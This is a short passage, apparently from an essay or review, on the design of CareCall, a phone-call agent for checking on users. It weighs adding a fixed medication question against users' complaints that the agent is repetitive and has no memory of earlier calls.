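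CareCall left the original domain, and the officials' requests would have moved it part of the way back. Jo and colleagues describe a trade-off in which open-ended agents are better for emotional support and task-oriented ones for collecting information. The script-aligned counselling agents are some evidence that one agent can do some of both. CareCall could have used a program to ensure that the question about medication came up once per call, while leaving the rest of the conversation free.

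Some CareCall users might have disliked even a single fixed question. One preferred the agent to the public health officers, whom he found perfunctory because they asked one or two questions and hung up. Others already found the agent repetitive, partly because it had no memory of earlier calls, and one woman said she could predict its next question. A single fixed question would do little harm if the agent remembered the previous week's answer and followed up on it. Repeating a full dementia questionnaire twice a week would make the calls more like the check-ups these users disliked.
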